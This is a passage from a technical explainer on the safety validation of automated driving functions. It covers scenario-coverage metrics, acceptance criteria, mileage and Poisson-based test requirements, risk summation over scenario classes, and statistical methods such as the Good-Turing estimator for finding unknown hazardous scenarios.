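| 1 | 23 | 9 |
| 2 | 199 | 36 |
| 3 | 825 | 144 |
| 4 | 1,656 | 432 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 1,296 |

The case for testing only small combinations of inputs comes from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90 per cent of failures. Perception failures may depend on larger combinations. The cut-in in spray at night combines three attributes, and the detector in the spray tests did worst when the other car's brake lights were also on, which adds a fourth. The 2019 paper therefore uses combinatorial tests for attributes with discrete values and actively searches for failures over the continuous ones.

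Finding the smallest set of tests is NP-hard, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so no known method does it efficiently for large catalogues. *ComOpT* (2021) presents an open-source tool for this kind of testing that leaves out impossible combinations, such as a left turn on a straight road. Its tests of Baidu's Apollo software revealed collisions with crossing pedestrians and failures to make simple right turns.

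### Density within a class

Speeds and gaps vary continuously, so testers often divide each range into bins and count the bins that contain a test. The result is flattering if they count one parameter at a time, as Chandra Shekar and Arab (2026), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, do with their Scenario Coverage Index (SCI):

```
SCI = Σ w_j × (bins tested for parameter j / all bins for parameter j)
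```

The weights *w* add up to 1. For road users who cross in front of a car, Chandra Shekar and Arab divided five parameters into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 bins, ran about 1,000 scenarios and reported 100 per cent coverage. Nine well-chosen scenarios would have achieved the same score, because it counts each parameter's bins separately. The bins form 15,120 combinations, and 1,000 scenarios can cover at most 6.6 per cent of them. The paper also uses a more informative measure, the share of combinations identified as critical that the tests included, which was 87 per cent.

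Another approach is to measure volume. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) defines coverage as the volume of the scenario space in which someone has verified safety, divided by the total volume for the ODD. A test is a single point and has no volume, so testers need a rule for how far its result extends. Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues (2023), in *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently*, draw an ellipsoid around each scenario. A point *x* counts as covered by a scenario with values *s* if

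```
Σ ((x_j − s_j) / p_j)² ≤ 1
```

where *p_j* is the distance that the result may extend along parameter *j*. They applied this to 13,599 pairs of entry and exit speeds from inD, another set of drone recordings, and obtained a coverage of 81.5 per cent. The remaining 18.5 per cent is the volume that they expected further recordings of the same kind to fill, so the figure does not refer to all conceivable speeds. With a larger set of 1.6 million trajectories, they found no stable limit, because occasional recording errors kept adding points in new regions.

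Under this measure, the number of tests needed rises steeply with the number of parameters. If each tested cut-in covers 5 per cent of a parameter's range in either direction, covering speed difference and gap alone takes at least 128 tests, even if the ellipses could fit together without overlapping. Covering all four parameters of the illustrative class takes more than 32,000. Extending a test result to its neighbourhood also assumes that the function behaves smoothly, and Betschinske and colleagues consider the extension more credible if someone has shown that it does.

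A volume of 95 per cent can still conceal one large hole. Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Paracosm*, therefore measure dispersion, the volume of the largest box that contains no test:

```
dispersion(A) = largest volume of any box B that contains no test from A
```

If testers run cut-ins with gaps of 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 60 metres, the largest hole is 30 metres wide, or 60 per cent of the range. Majumdar and colleagues combine this measure with *t*-wise testing. Every combination of *t* discrete values must occur, and for each discrete setting tested, the continuous values must leave no hole larger than a chosen ε. The 36 tests above would fail the second condition unless testers repeated each one with many speeds and gaps.

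*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that dispersion is hard to compute when there are many parameters and can be too pessimistic. An alternative is star discrepancy, the largest difference between a region's share of the tests and its share of the volume. If 60 per cent of the tests lie in a region with 20 per cent of the volume, the difference for that region is 0.4.

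All these measures need limits for the ranges. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) uses the smallest and largest values in the test suite itself as the limits. If a suite's cut-in gaps ran from 20 to 40 metres, leaving out every gap under 20 metres would not lower its coverage score. Taking the limits from the ODD avoids this problem.

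The narrower the regions of interest, the finer the grid should be. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car approaching a truck that blocks a T-junction, at different speeds and times to collision. Compared with a fine grid of 1,165 runs, a coarse grid of 25 runs misplaced the limit for avoiding the crash by up to half a second. The car could no longer avoid the crash but could still reduce its severity in only 22 of the fine grid's runs, and a grid of 25 runs could easily miss a region that small.

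Arab and colleagues also calculate how many tests each class needs if the measured success rate is to lie within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ:

```
tests per class ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)
```

For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 738 tests per class, or 956,448 for the whole catalogue. This guarantee holds for one class at a time, although they present it as holding for every class at once. Covering all 1,296 classes together requires replacing 2/δ with 2 × 1,296/δ, which raises the number to 2,172 tests per class and about 2.8 million in total. That many tests are feasible in simulation but not on a test track.

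### Matching traffic scenes as graphs

Attribute lists become unwieldy when several vehicles matter at once. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, instead represent a traffic scene as a graph. Each road user is a node, and each edge records that one road user follows another, drives in a neighbouring lane or comes from the opposite direction. Their method has four steps:

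1. Draw a small graph, called an archetype, for each typical situation, such as a cut-in.
2. Convert every recorded or simulated scene into a graph.
3. Search each scene for a part with the same structure as an archetype.
4. Count how often each archetype occurs, alone and together with others.

The study defined 18 archetypes and compared 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2.0, recorded in six American cities, with 2,050 scenes generated in CARLA. Across both sets, the archetypes covered 62 per cent of the nodes. Comparing individual archetypes is more useful to a tester. A cut-out at an intersection appeared in 8.2 per cent of the real scenes but only 0.3 per cent of the simulated ones, while simple following was more common in the simulation (42.3 against 31.8 per cent).

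They also looked for gaps in speed within an archetype. A speed range counted as a gap if it held at least 0.5 per cent of the real data and its share of the CARLA data was less than 15 per cent of its share of the real data. In scenes with one vehicle ahead and another in a neighbouring lane, CARLA had too few vehicles in the neighbouring lane driving at 12 to 15 m/s. Measuring class coverage alone would not have revealed this gap, since the archetype occurred in both datasets.

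To avoid drawing archetypes by hand, Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to convert each graph into a list of 192 numbers, so that similar scenes get similar lists. Testers could then look for real scenes whose lists are not close to that of any simulated scene. The paper illustrates this with plots but gives no coverage percentage for it. Both methods use real traffic as the reference, so developers of a motorway function would need motorway recordings.

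### Why a high score can mislead

A coverage score depends on the choice of attributes. Suppose testers have run each of the 1,296 classes once and then add "spray" and "no spray" as a new attribute. The catalogue now has 2,592 classes, and coverage falls from 100 to 50 per cent although the car is as safe as before. A team can also raise its score by removing an attribute or using broad categories. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would cover every moment of any recording. They suggest taking the tags from the ODD description and the matching ISO standards. If a team also fixes the list before testing and publishes it with the score, an assessor can at least see what the score leaves out.

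Missing data causes a similar problem. Failing to record a vehicle does not lower the score, and falsely detected scenarios raise it. De Gelder and colleagues therefore distinguish coverage from completeness, which is whether the data and descriptions contain all relevant details. They leave measuring completeness to future work. None of these coverage measures can count a condition that nobody has listed, and estimating how many such conditions remain requires other statistical methods.

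Most of these measures also treat rare and common classes alike. One reply is to weight each class by its exposure:

```
Weighted coverage = exposure of the tested classes / exposure of all classes
```

In the CARLA experiment with trees, 15 of the 360 classes for roads and traffic contained 75 per cent of all segments. Testing only those 15 would give a plain coverage of 4 per cent and a weighted coverage of 75 per cent. Developers need both figures, because the weighted one is closer to what a driver would experience, but a rare and deadly class barely affects it. As a compromise, Arab and colleagues suggest allocating additional tests in proportion to the square root of exposure. A class that is 100 times rarer than another then receives a tenth as many additional tests.

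Whether equal treatment is a weakness depends on where the failures are. In their work on the statistical foundation of scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues consider a function whose failures all lie in one class. Dividing the tests equally among the classes works better than sampling from ordinary driving if that class is rare in traffic, but worse if it is common. Suppose there are 12,960 tests, enough for ten per class. If the class makes up one in 100,000 traffic situations and the function fails in 20 per cent of the situations in that class, equal division has an 89 per cent chance of finding a failure, compared with 3 per cent for sampling. If the class makes up one in 100 traffic situations and the function fails in 1 per cent of them, the chances are 10 per cent for equal division and 73 per cent for sampling.

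Coverage of inputs also leaves open what happened during the test. If the ego vehicle brakes gently in every cut-in, its emergency braking remains untested, however many gaps the testers have tried. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore include the vehicle's behaviour and the kind of failure among the attributes they count, both singly and in pairs:

```
Coverage = α × Σ w_d × Cov_d + (1 − α) × Cov_pair
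```

Cov_d is the share of values reached for attribute *d*, Cov_pair is the share of pairs reached, and α sets their relative weight. Cui and colleagues also separate the conditions that testers requested from those that occurred, and count only plausible results that do not repeat earlier ones. Requested and actual conditions can differ in simulators that generate traffic with a neural network. For example, a request for a pedestrian on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene with only vehicles. Of 360 requests to one such simulator, 304 produced runs that fully met the requested conditions and 56 produced runs that met them only in part.

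However, varied behaviour does not always make tests useful. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) compared simulated pedestrians and called a test interesting if one of them stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Pedestrians who moved at random covered by far the most actions. But with one pedestrian per test, only 3.8 per cent of their tests were interesting, compared with 16 per cent for pedestrians trained by trial and error. Because each test ended as soon as it became interesting, the trained pedestrians had less time to produce new situations, which lowered their coverage score.

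## How do test results become an estimate of residual risk?

For each scenario class, engineers multiply how often the driving function will encounter scenarios in that class by how likely it is to behave hazardously in them. They add up the results for all classes, include an allowance for scenarios missing from the catalogue, and compare the total with the risk they will accept. The accepted risk also determines how many tests they need, because a short series of tests without a failure is weak evidence about rare events.

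### Four principles for setting an acceptance criterion

ISO 21448 permits acceptance criteria in words as well as numbers, but the four principles it gives as examples all lead to numbers. Betschinske and colleagues list the data that each one needs:

| Principle | What it requires | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance (PRB) | The function prevents more harm than it adds | An analysis of how much risk the function removes |
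| GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good") | The function is at least as safe overall as a comparable system | Accident statistics, or the criteria for an established system |
| ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") | Developers reduce the risk until further measures are no longer practicable | Studies of what further measures would involve |
| Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) | The function adds very little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group | Mortality statistics |

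The principles can conflict. Suppose the function causes nine deaths over a distance in which human drivers cause ten, and an affordable second camera would reduce the deaths to five. Without that camera, the function satisfies GAMAB but not ALARP.

Developers mostly take their figures from fatality databases or recordings of everyday driving, according to *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022). Ciuffo and colleagues discuss the indicative figure in the European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles, which is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. It comes from accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars on all kinds of road. A manufacturer may justify a different figure, which for a motorway function should come from motorway data. The calculations below use 10⁻⁷ for convenience.

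*Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) cites a suggestion that the public will accept automated vehicles only if they are at least four to five times as safe as human drivers. A factor of five would lower the limit to 2 × 10⁻⁸ and require five times as much testing.

A criterion can also apply to a single hazardous behaviour. In an ISO example, an emergency braking system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers in a country cover 700 billion kilometres a year and cause 70,000 such collisions, the limit is one unnecessary braking in 10 million kilometres. Developers could apply the same reasoning to the phantom objects that the motorway function detects in spray. The limit is strict in one respect, because most unnecessary braking does not end in a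 crash. But Betschinske and colleagues, who interpret the example as a positive risk balance, point out that it also assumes the system prevents every rear-end collision, which no such system does.

### Proof by mileage

The most direct way to show that a function meets the limit would be to drive it until the evidence is sufficient. If harmful events occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate *R*, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none in τ hours is

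```
P(no event) = e^(−R × τ)
```

A function that is slightly too dangerous can therefore pass by luck. To keep the probability of this below 5 per cent, the developers choose τ so that a function exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of an event-free drive. In general,

```
τ = −ln(1 − confidence) / R
```

At 95 per cent confidence the numerator is about 3, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires 30 million hours without an event. A hundred cars driving eight hours a day would need 103 years. The result would apply only to the version tested, which its developers would have replaced many times by then. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* and Betschinske and colleagues both describe this kind of proof as infeasible for automated driving. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for the safety of automated driving, suggested about as much road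 testing for Level 3 as for current Level 2 systems. That much testing is affordable but cannot prove a limit of this kind.

The test is also hard to pass for a function that is safer than required, because a single event means failure. A function that causes harm at half the permitted rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing the 30 million hours without an event, and one at a tenth of the rate has a 74 per cent chance. The developers cannot make up for an event by driving further, because each extension gives an unsafe function another chance to pass. They can decide beforehand to tolerate one event, but the test then takes 47 million hours.

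ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level, but its example uses 67 per cent. Betschinske and colleagues write that raising this to 99 per cent would require 4.6 times the distance. The formula gives a factor of 4.2 for that increase, and 4.6 is the factor for an increase from 63 per cent.

The sources also use the symbol α in opposite senses. In ISO 21448 and in the paper by Putze and colleagues, α is the confidence, such as 0.95. Betschinske and colleagues use it for the permitted probability of error, such as 0.05, so their formula is −ln(α)/*R*. Putting 0.95 into that formula gives 513,000 hours instead of 30 million.

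The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which may not hold. If failures cluster on wet nights, a long run without an event is more likely than the formula predicts, so the true confidence is lower. Wet nights must also make up as large a share of the test hours as of customers' driving, or the result applies to easier driving than theirs.

### From accepted harm to tolerable behaviour

Most hazardous behaviour ends without injury, so developers can observe it far more often than harm. An example in Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 uses this to shorten the test. It follows the causal chain from hazardous behaviour to harm and assigns a probability to each step:

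```
A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)
```

A_H is the accepted rate of harm and R_HB is the rate of hazardous behaviour. P(E|HB) is the probability that the behaviour occurs in circumstances where it can do harm. P(C|E) is the probability that nobody can then control the situation, and P(S|C) is the probability that the outcome is as severe as the criterion specifies. The tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour follows by division:

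```
R_HB = A_H / (P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C))
```

Suppose the hazardous behaviour is late braking. In one case in ten another car is close and slow enough to be hit, in one of ten such cases neither the driver nor the system prevents the collision, and the developers cautiously count every collision as fatal. Then

```
R_HB = 10⁻⁷ / (0.1 × 0.1 × 1) = 10⁻⁵ per hour
τ    = 3.0 / 10⁻⁵ = 300,000 hours
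```

The requirement falls from 30 million hours to 300,000, which a hundred cars driving eight hours a day could complete in just over a year. The 300,000 hours are a validation target, because completing them without late braking supports the claim that the function meets the acceptance criterion.

The saving depends on the three probabilities. If drivers fail to prevent half the collisions instead of a tenth, the function needs 1.5 million hours of testing. Betschinske and colleagues note that the formula also does not account for the uncertainty in each probability. Someone also has to notice every late braking during the test, including the many without consequences.

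### Three objections and a summed bound

Putze and colleagues raise three objections to the ISO formula, one of which is that the probability of severe harm should be conditioned on everything that came before it, so the last factor should be P(S|C, E, HB). Suppose a tenth of all uncontrolled collisions are severe, but three tenths of those that follow late braking at motorway speed are. Using the general figure for the late-braking case would make the tolerable rate three times too high.

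They also object that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm, as in their example of the truck with ice on its roof. If each behaviour is allowed to cause harm at the full accepted rate, two of them together can exceed it.

Finally, the standard assumes that developers know the three probabilities from field data, but these depend on the system. A function that works only in traffic jams, or one that chooses motorway routes, will more often have a truck ahead of it. Developers therefore need to justify using figures from human drivers or from an earlier product.

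Putze and colleagues propose adding up all the known chains that end in the harm *H*:

```
P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)
```

The sum runs over every combination of a triggering condition *T*, a hazardous behaviour *B* and a hazardous event *E*. It is an upper bound because it counts some cases twice when two chains occur together. A more exact formula can subtract these cases, but it requires more probabilities. Here is the bound for the two hazards in the cut-in, with illustrative values and rates per hour in place of the first probability:

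| Factor | Late braking in spray | Braking for a phantom object |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | 0.02 per hour | 0.05 per hour |
| Hazardous behaviour | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| Hazardous event | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Harm | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Product | 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |

Each hazard is below the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, but the total is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so a team that checked the hazards separately would approve a function that exceeds the limit.

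The proposal answers the objections but requires evidence for every factor in every chain. Putze examined where this evidence could come from in the ice example. Track tests and simulation can show how the car behaves and what harm follows, and traffic data can show how often the hazardous event occurs. None of the three can show how often trucks carry ice. The bound also assumes that harm arises only through chains that someone has identified.

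### Adding up the classes

Scenario classes give the calculation a practical form, because developers can test within a class and measure separately how often it occurs. For hazardous behaviour,

```
R_HB = Σ λ_k × p_k + R_u
```

where λ_k is the number of times per hour that the function meets class *k*, and p_k is the probability that it then behaves hazardously. R_u is the rate of hazardous behaviour in scenarios outside the catalogue, and developers have to estimate it by other means. Overlapping classes make the sum too high, which is safe but wasteful.

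Suppose the motorway function meets two cut-ins per hour. If cut-ins could use the whole tolerable rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the function could fail in at most 5 in a million. The Poisson argument applies to cut-ins as it does to hours, so the developers would need

```
3.0 / (5 × 10⁻⁶) = 600,000 failure-free cut-ins
```

This takes as much driving as before, since 300,000 hours contain 600,000 cut-ins. But the other classes and the uncatalogued scenarios also need a share of the total. If cut-ins get a twentieth, the function may fail in only one of four million cut-ins, and the requirement rises to 12 million failure-free cut-ins, or six million hours on the road.

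Confidence also falls when developers combine results. Betschinske and colleagues state that if two estimates have error probabilities α₁ and α₂, the combined result holds with a confidence of at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). By the same rule, if twenty classes each pass at 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed confidence in their sum is zero, because 20 × 0.05 = 1. A guarantee of 95 per cent overall would require 99.75 per cent for each class, which doubles the 12 million cut-ins to 24 million. The rule is pessimistic, and a joint analysis of all the classes can give a tighter bound.

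Hazardous behaviour is also more dangerous in some classes than in others. The tolerable rate of 10⁻⁵ was based on the assumption that one late braking in a hundred leads to harm. That share may be higher in cut-ins, where the other car is close by definition. If it were one in twenty, the tolerable rate for cut-ins would be only a fifth as high. Developers can avoid this problem by estimating the probability of harm separately for each class and adding up the expected harm instead of the hazardous behaviour.

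*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes dividing the accepted risk differently, with a limit for each level of severity that no single functional scenario may exceed. To check a functional scenario against the limit, testers need its exposure and the probability of each concrete scenario within it. A fixed limit per scenario is easy to apply, but the total risk allowed then depends on how finely the catalogue is divided. Twenty scenarios with a limit of 10⁻⁷ each allow 2 × 10⁻⁶ altogether, and splitting each in two would double that.

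Ciuffo and colleagues warn that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because these risks mostly arise in rare conditions. Weighting each class by its frequency, which they also require for simulated scenarios, partly addresses this concern, but it does not help when the frequencies are uncertain, as they usually are for rare conditions.

### What simulation saves

On the road, a cut-in occurs on average once every half hour, so encountering 12 million of them would take six million hours of driving. A simulator can run cut-ins one after another. At a minute each, 12 million take 200,000 hours of computing, or about eight days on a thousand simulators. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed.

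Speeds and gaps for the simulated cut-ins can come from traffic recordings, but sensor weaknesses need their own statistical models. According to Ciuffo and colleagues, the validity of the whole result depends on both. Suppose spray causes the real function to brake late in one of every 100,000 cut-ins, and the simulator does not model spray. All 12 million simulated runs could succeed, yet at two cut-ins per hour the real function would brake late 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, twice the total allowance for all classes.

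Developers can also run a new software version on complete recordings of earlier test drives and estimate how many collisions it would have had. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest searching these runs for situations where the function nearly failed, then varying those situations in scenario-based tests. This makes better use of expensive road data, though the limits of replay described earlier still apply.

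### A risk estimate for three scenario classes

In 2021, de Gelder and colleagues carried out the whole calculation for an adaptive cruise control system. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50-kilometre route six times, on city streets, country roads and motorways. From the resulting 63 hours of data, the researchers extracted 1,300 scenarios in which the car ahead braked, 297 cut-ins and 291 approaches to a slower car.

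For each class, they estimated the probability of a crash by importance sampling, based on a first round of 10,000 random simulations. A statistical model based on real rear-end crashes converted the speed of each simulated impact into the probability of at least a moderate injury. To measure controllability, they ran the simulations with and without a human driver who could take over:

| Class | Times met per hour | Injury probability without the driver | Share of the risk that remains with the driver | Injuries per hour |
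|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5% | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Cut-in | 4.7 | about 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Almost 100% | 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Slower car ahead | 4.6 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0008% | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The three classes together give at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour, or one in about 43,000 hours. Cut-ins account for three quarters of this because they happen too fast for the driver to help. Without the driver, braking by the car ahead would cause about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ injuries per hour, and cut-ins less than a tenth as many. The simulated driver reacted in 0.92 seconds on average, which is too fast for someone who is not watching the road, so developers of a Level 3 function cannot reuse these controllability figures.

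De Gelder and colleagues also added triggering conditions. Limiting the car's braking to 3 m/s², as on a slippery road, raised the risk about fiftyfold when the car ahead braked but changed it little in cut-ins. These figures apply only while the condition lasts. If roads were that slippery 1 per cent of the time, independently of the traffic, the overall risk from cars braking ahead would rise by about half. The study did not measure how often the conditions occur, and spray would not be independent of the traffic.

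The estimates have other weaknesses. The drivers covered one route, in daylight and good weather. The number of scenarios per hour did not follow a Poisson distribution, probably because cut-ins depend on the road, the driver and the time of day, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. At 4.7 cut-ins per hour instead of two, for example, the 600,000 failure-free cut-ins above would become 1.4 million. For the scenario with a slower car ahead, the statistical uncertainty was nearly as large as the estimate. The distribution of cut-ins is based on only 297 examples.

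The study is most useful for comparing scenario classes or design changes, because some of these errors affect both sides of a comparison alike. The later paper *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, 2023) proposes using residual risk to decide whether a system may go on public roads. That use depends on the absolute risk estimate, so it needs much better data.

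### Ten ways to reduce road testing

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten the drive the Poisson formula requires. They asked whether developers can calculate the reduction, whether the result remains valid, whether the method is ready for use, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. In the table, + means good, 0 neutral and − poor. A range means the rating depends on how developers apply the method.

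| Method | Saving calculable | Result valid | Ready for use | Works from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derive a rate of hazardous behaviour from the accepted harm | + | 0 to + | + | + |
| Split hazardous behaviour into trigger and response | + | 0 to + | 0 to + | − to + |
| Test redundant channels separately | + | 0 | + | − |
| Accept less certainty | + | − | + | + |
| Sequential testing | + | 0 | + | + |
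| Bayesian statistics | + | − to + | − to + | + |
| Drive demanding routes | − to + | − | − | 0 to + |
| Extrapolate from near misses | + | − to + | 0 | − to + |
| Adapt old recordings to a new vehicle | + | 0 | − | − |
| Scenario-based testing | 0 to + | 0 | 0 | − to + |

The researchers stress that the ratings are their own judgement. None of the methods is both widely accepted and fully worked out, and none replaces road testing.

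Redundant sensors could reduce the amount of testing the most. If a camera and a radar each miss one car in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same car once in a million. Demonstrating the one-in-1,000 rate takes about 3,000 failure-free cut-ins for each sensor, while demonstrating the one-in-a-million rate directly for the pair takes about three million. But if a shared cause makes both sensors miss the car in one cut-in in 10,000, the true probability of a joint miss is about a hundred times higher. The reduction in testing is also lost if the software discards objects that only the radar reports.

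Sequential testing checks the evidence continuously, so an event during the drive does not force the developers to start again. However, it rarely shortens a drive that goes well. At 99 per cent confidence, its shortest possible drive is shorter than the one the ordinary formula requires only if the developers accept a probability of about 92 per cent or more of rejecting a function that is better than required.

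Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses beliefs about the failure rate before the test. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, leaves the 300,000 hours unchanged. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to very low rates, reduces them to 192,000 without any additional driving. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend the uniform prior until there is an accepted way to turn knowledge of earlier systems into a better one.

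Extreme value analysis estimates crash frequency from the distribution of near misses, which are much more common. In published studies it agreed with accident statistics and needed far less driving, but its results depended strongly on which measure of danger was used. Choosing demanding test routes is more speculative. Importance sampling could in theory correct for the bias this introduces, but Betschinske and colleagues found no one who had done this for road tests. Their only source on adapting old recordings to new sensors was a 2021 press release.

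Scenario-based testing gets middling ratings because nobody has established how many kilometres of driving a set of scenarios is equivalent to or how much coverage is enough. Betschinske and colleagues expect it to shape future validation but think some road testing will remain necessary, since developers check coverage against recorded traffic.

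## How are unknown hazardous scenarios found?

Developers find unknown hazardous scenarios mainly by driving, first in tests on public roads and later in the cars that people use. The risk sum needs an estimate for scenarios outside the catalogue, and tests within the catalogue's classes cannot provide that estimate, because a tester can vary only the parameters that somebody has written down. In December 2023, for example, two driverless taxis in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. If nobody had thought of such a load when writing a catalogue, the catalogue would have no parameter for the angle, however many speeds and gaps it covered. Recombining known features produces some situations that nobody has pictured, but each feature still has to come from a person or a recording.

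### What Clauses 11 and 13 ask for

Under Clause 11, developers must show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard recommends exploring scenarios on real roads and testing a fleet over a long period. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, which summarises a draft of the standard, describes the aim as making it sufficiently unlikely that the car will encounter further unknown and unsafe scenarios, so developers don't have to find every one.

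The search continues after release under Clause 13. Monitoring can also show whether the residual risk estimated at release was accurate. Suppose the developers predicted one late braking per 100,000 hours, and customers drive 300,000 hours in the first month. Three late brakings would fit the prediction. If the estimate were right, ten or more would occur in only about one such month in 900, so the developers should conclude that it was wrong.

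### A few common scenarios or many rare ones

Zhu describes the exposure of different scenarios as a long tail, in which a few scenarios are common and a great many are rare. The length of the tail determines how much a road test can achieve. Take two functions that each behave hazardously once in 10,000 hours, and drive each for 300,000 hours:

| | Ten hazardous scenarios, each once in 100,000 hours | A thousand, each once in 10 million hours |
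|---|---|---|
| Hazardous events in the test | About 30 | About 30 |
| Different scenarios found | 9 or 10 | About 30 |
| Risk left after repairing them all | 5% | 97% |

Both teams see the same number of events and repair every cause they find, but only the team with the short tail has made its function much safer. Each team can tell whether its tail is short or long by checking how often scenarios repeat. If the same few keep recurring, little remains to be found, but if almost every event is new, most of the tail is still undiscovered.

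### Searching before release

Developers can find more failures in a road test by choosing difficult routes and times, such as motorways with roadworks on wet winter nights. If wet nights make up 2 per cent of ordinary driving and 40 per cent of the test, a failure that happens only on wet nights turns up 20 times as often. The drivers will also meet things that nobody planned, such as a ladder in the road. However, planners choose routes that they consider difficult, so the test does little to expose failures in situations that they believe the function handles well.

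A manufacturer can collect far more driving data by running the new function in cars that customers already own, a method often called shadow mode. The function receives the sensor data and calculates what it would do, but has no control over the car. Ten thousand cars driven for an hour a day would complete the 300,000 hours of the earlier example in a month. A program looks for disagreements between the function and the driver. If the function would have braked hard, but the driver carried on and nothing happened, the function probably reacted to an object that wasn't there. If the driver braked for a car that the function never reported, the function probably failed to detect it.

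Like a replayed recording, silent running can show that the function would have braked late, but not whether the other driver would have moved away. It also needs customers' cars with suitable sensors, and it misses cases where the driver and the function make the same mistake.

Another approach is to search recordings for anything that fits no class. A program can flag a manoeuvre that matches no category, or a value outside a class's range, such as a truck that cuts in 50 km/h slower than the ego vehicle. It can also measure how far a new scene lies from all earlier ones, for instance by comparing the lists of 192 numbers that Mühlenstädt and Bause calculate from their graphs. People then review what the program flags. Suppose 12 of 100,000 recordings show something new, and the program catches 10 of them but also flags 1 per cent of the others. The reviewers receive about 1,010 recordings,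 about one in a hundred of which is new.

Such a filter finds unusual scenes, which are not necessarily hazardous, and it can use only what the sensors recorded. The function can also mishandle a scene that looks ordinary.

Random variation in simulation is the cheapest method. A program randomly arranges vehicles and objects and sets the weather without regard to the scenario classes, and testers then examine the runs with dangerous outcomes. This can reveal dangerous combinations of familiar things, but it can't introduce anything the simulator lacks. For example, if every simulated vehicle faces the way it travels, no run will include a pickup being towed backwards.

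### Estimating what nobody has seen

A statistical method from the Second World War turns the idea of counting repeats into a number. According to *The Voice of Optimization* (2018), which uses it for a problem outside driving, Alan Turing wanted to test only some of the possible words when breaking the Enigma cipher, and needed to know how likely a word was that had not yet appeared. I. J. Good published the resulting estimator in 1953. For *N* recorded scenarios, of which *N₁* belong to classes seen exactly once,

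```
P(next scenario belongs to a new class) ≈ N₁ / N
```

This is because, if the recorded scenarios and the next one are in random order, each is equally likely to come last. The next scenario is new if its class occurs nowhere else in the set, so the probability that it is new is the share of scenarios in the whole set whose class occurs only once. *N₁/N* approximates this share from the scenarios recorded so far.

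Suppose a fleet has recorded 100,000 scenarios and 12 classes have occurred once. Then

```
12 / 100,000 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per scenario
1.2 × 10⁻⁴ × 10 scenarios per hour = 1.2 × 10⁻³ per hour
```

The fleet should encounter a new class about once in 830 hours. This rate is one of two factors in the missing term of the risk sum. The other is the probability that the function behaves hazardously in a class that is new to it. If unknown classes accounted for the whole tolerable rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour from the earlier example, the function could behave hazardously in at most one of every 120 encounters with them. Nobody can test this probability directly, although the function's record in classes that were new to earlier versions would give some indication.

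Twelve is a small number, so the estimate is uncertain. If it varies like a Poisson count, a 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 to 21, or one new class every 480 to 1,600 hours. *The Voice of Optimization* also gives a limit that holds for any distribution of classes with probability 1 − β:

```
P(new class) ≤ N₁/N + (2√2 + √3) × √( ln(3/β) / N )
```

With β = 0.05, the second term is 0.029, about 240 times the estimate. Reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about six billion scenarios. The limit is pessimistic because it covers even the least favourable distribution. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) calculates the worst average squared error when the number of possible classes is known. Developers know this number for a fixed grid but not for an open catalogue.

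The estimator assumes that the scenarios are independent and come from the same kind of driving that the cars will do later. Recorded traffic often violates both assumptions. If twenty cars pass the same overturned truck, they record the same rare class twenty times, so that class no longer counts as seen only once and the estimate is too low. Data recorded only in summer can't be used to estimate the unknown scenarios that winter driving will add.

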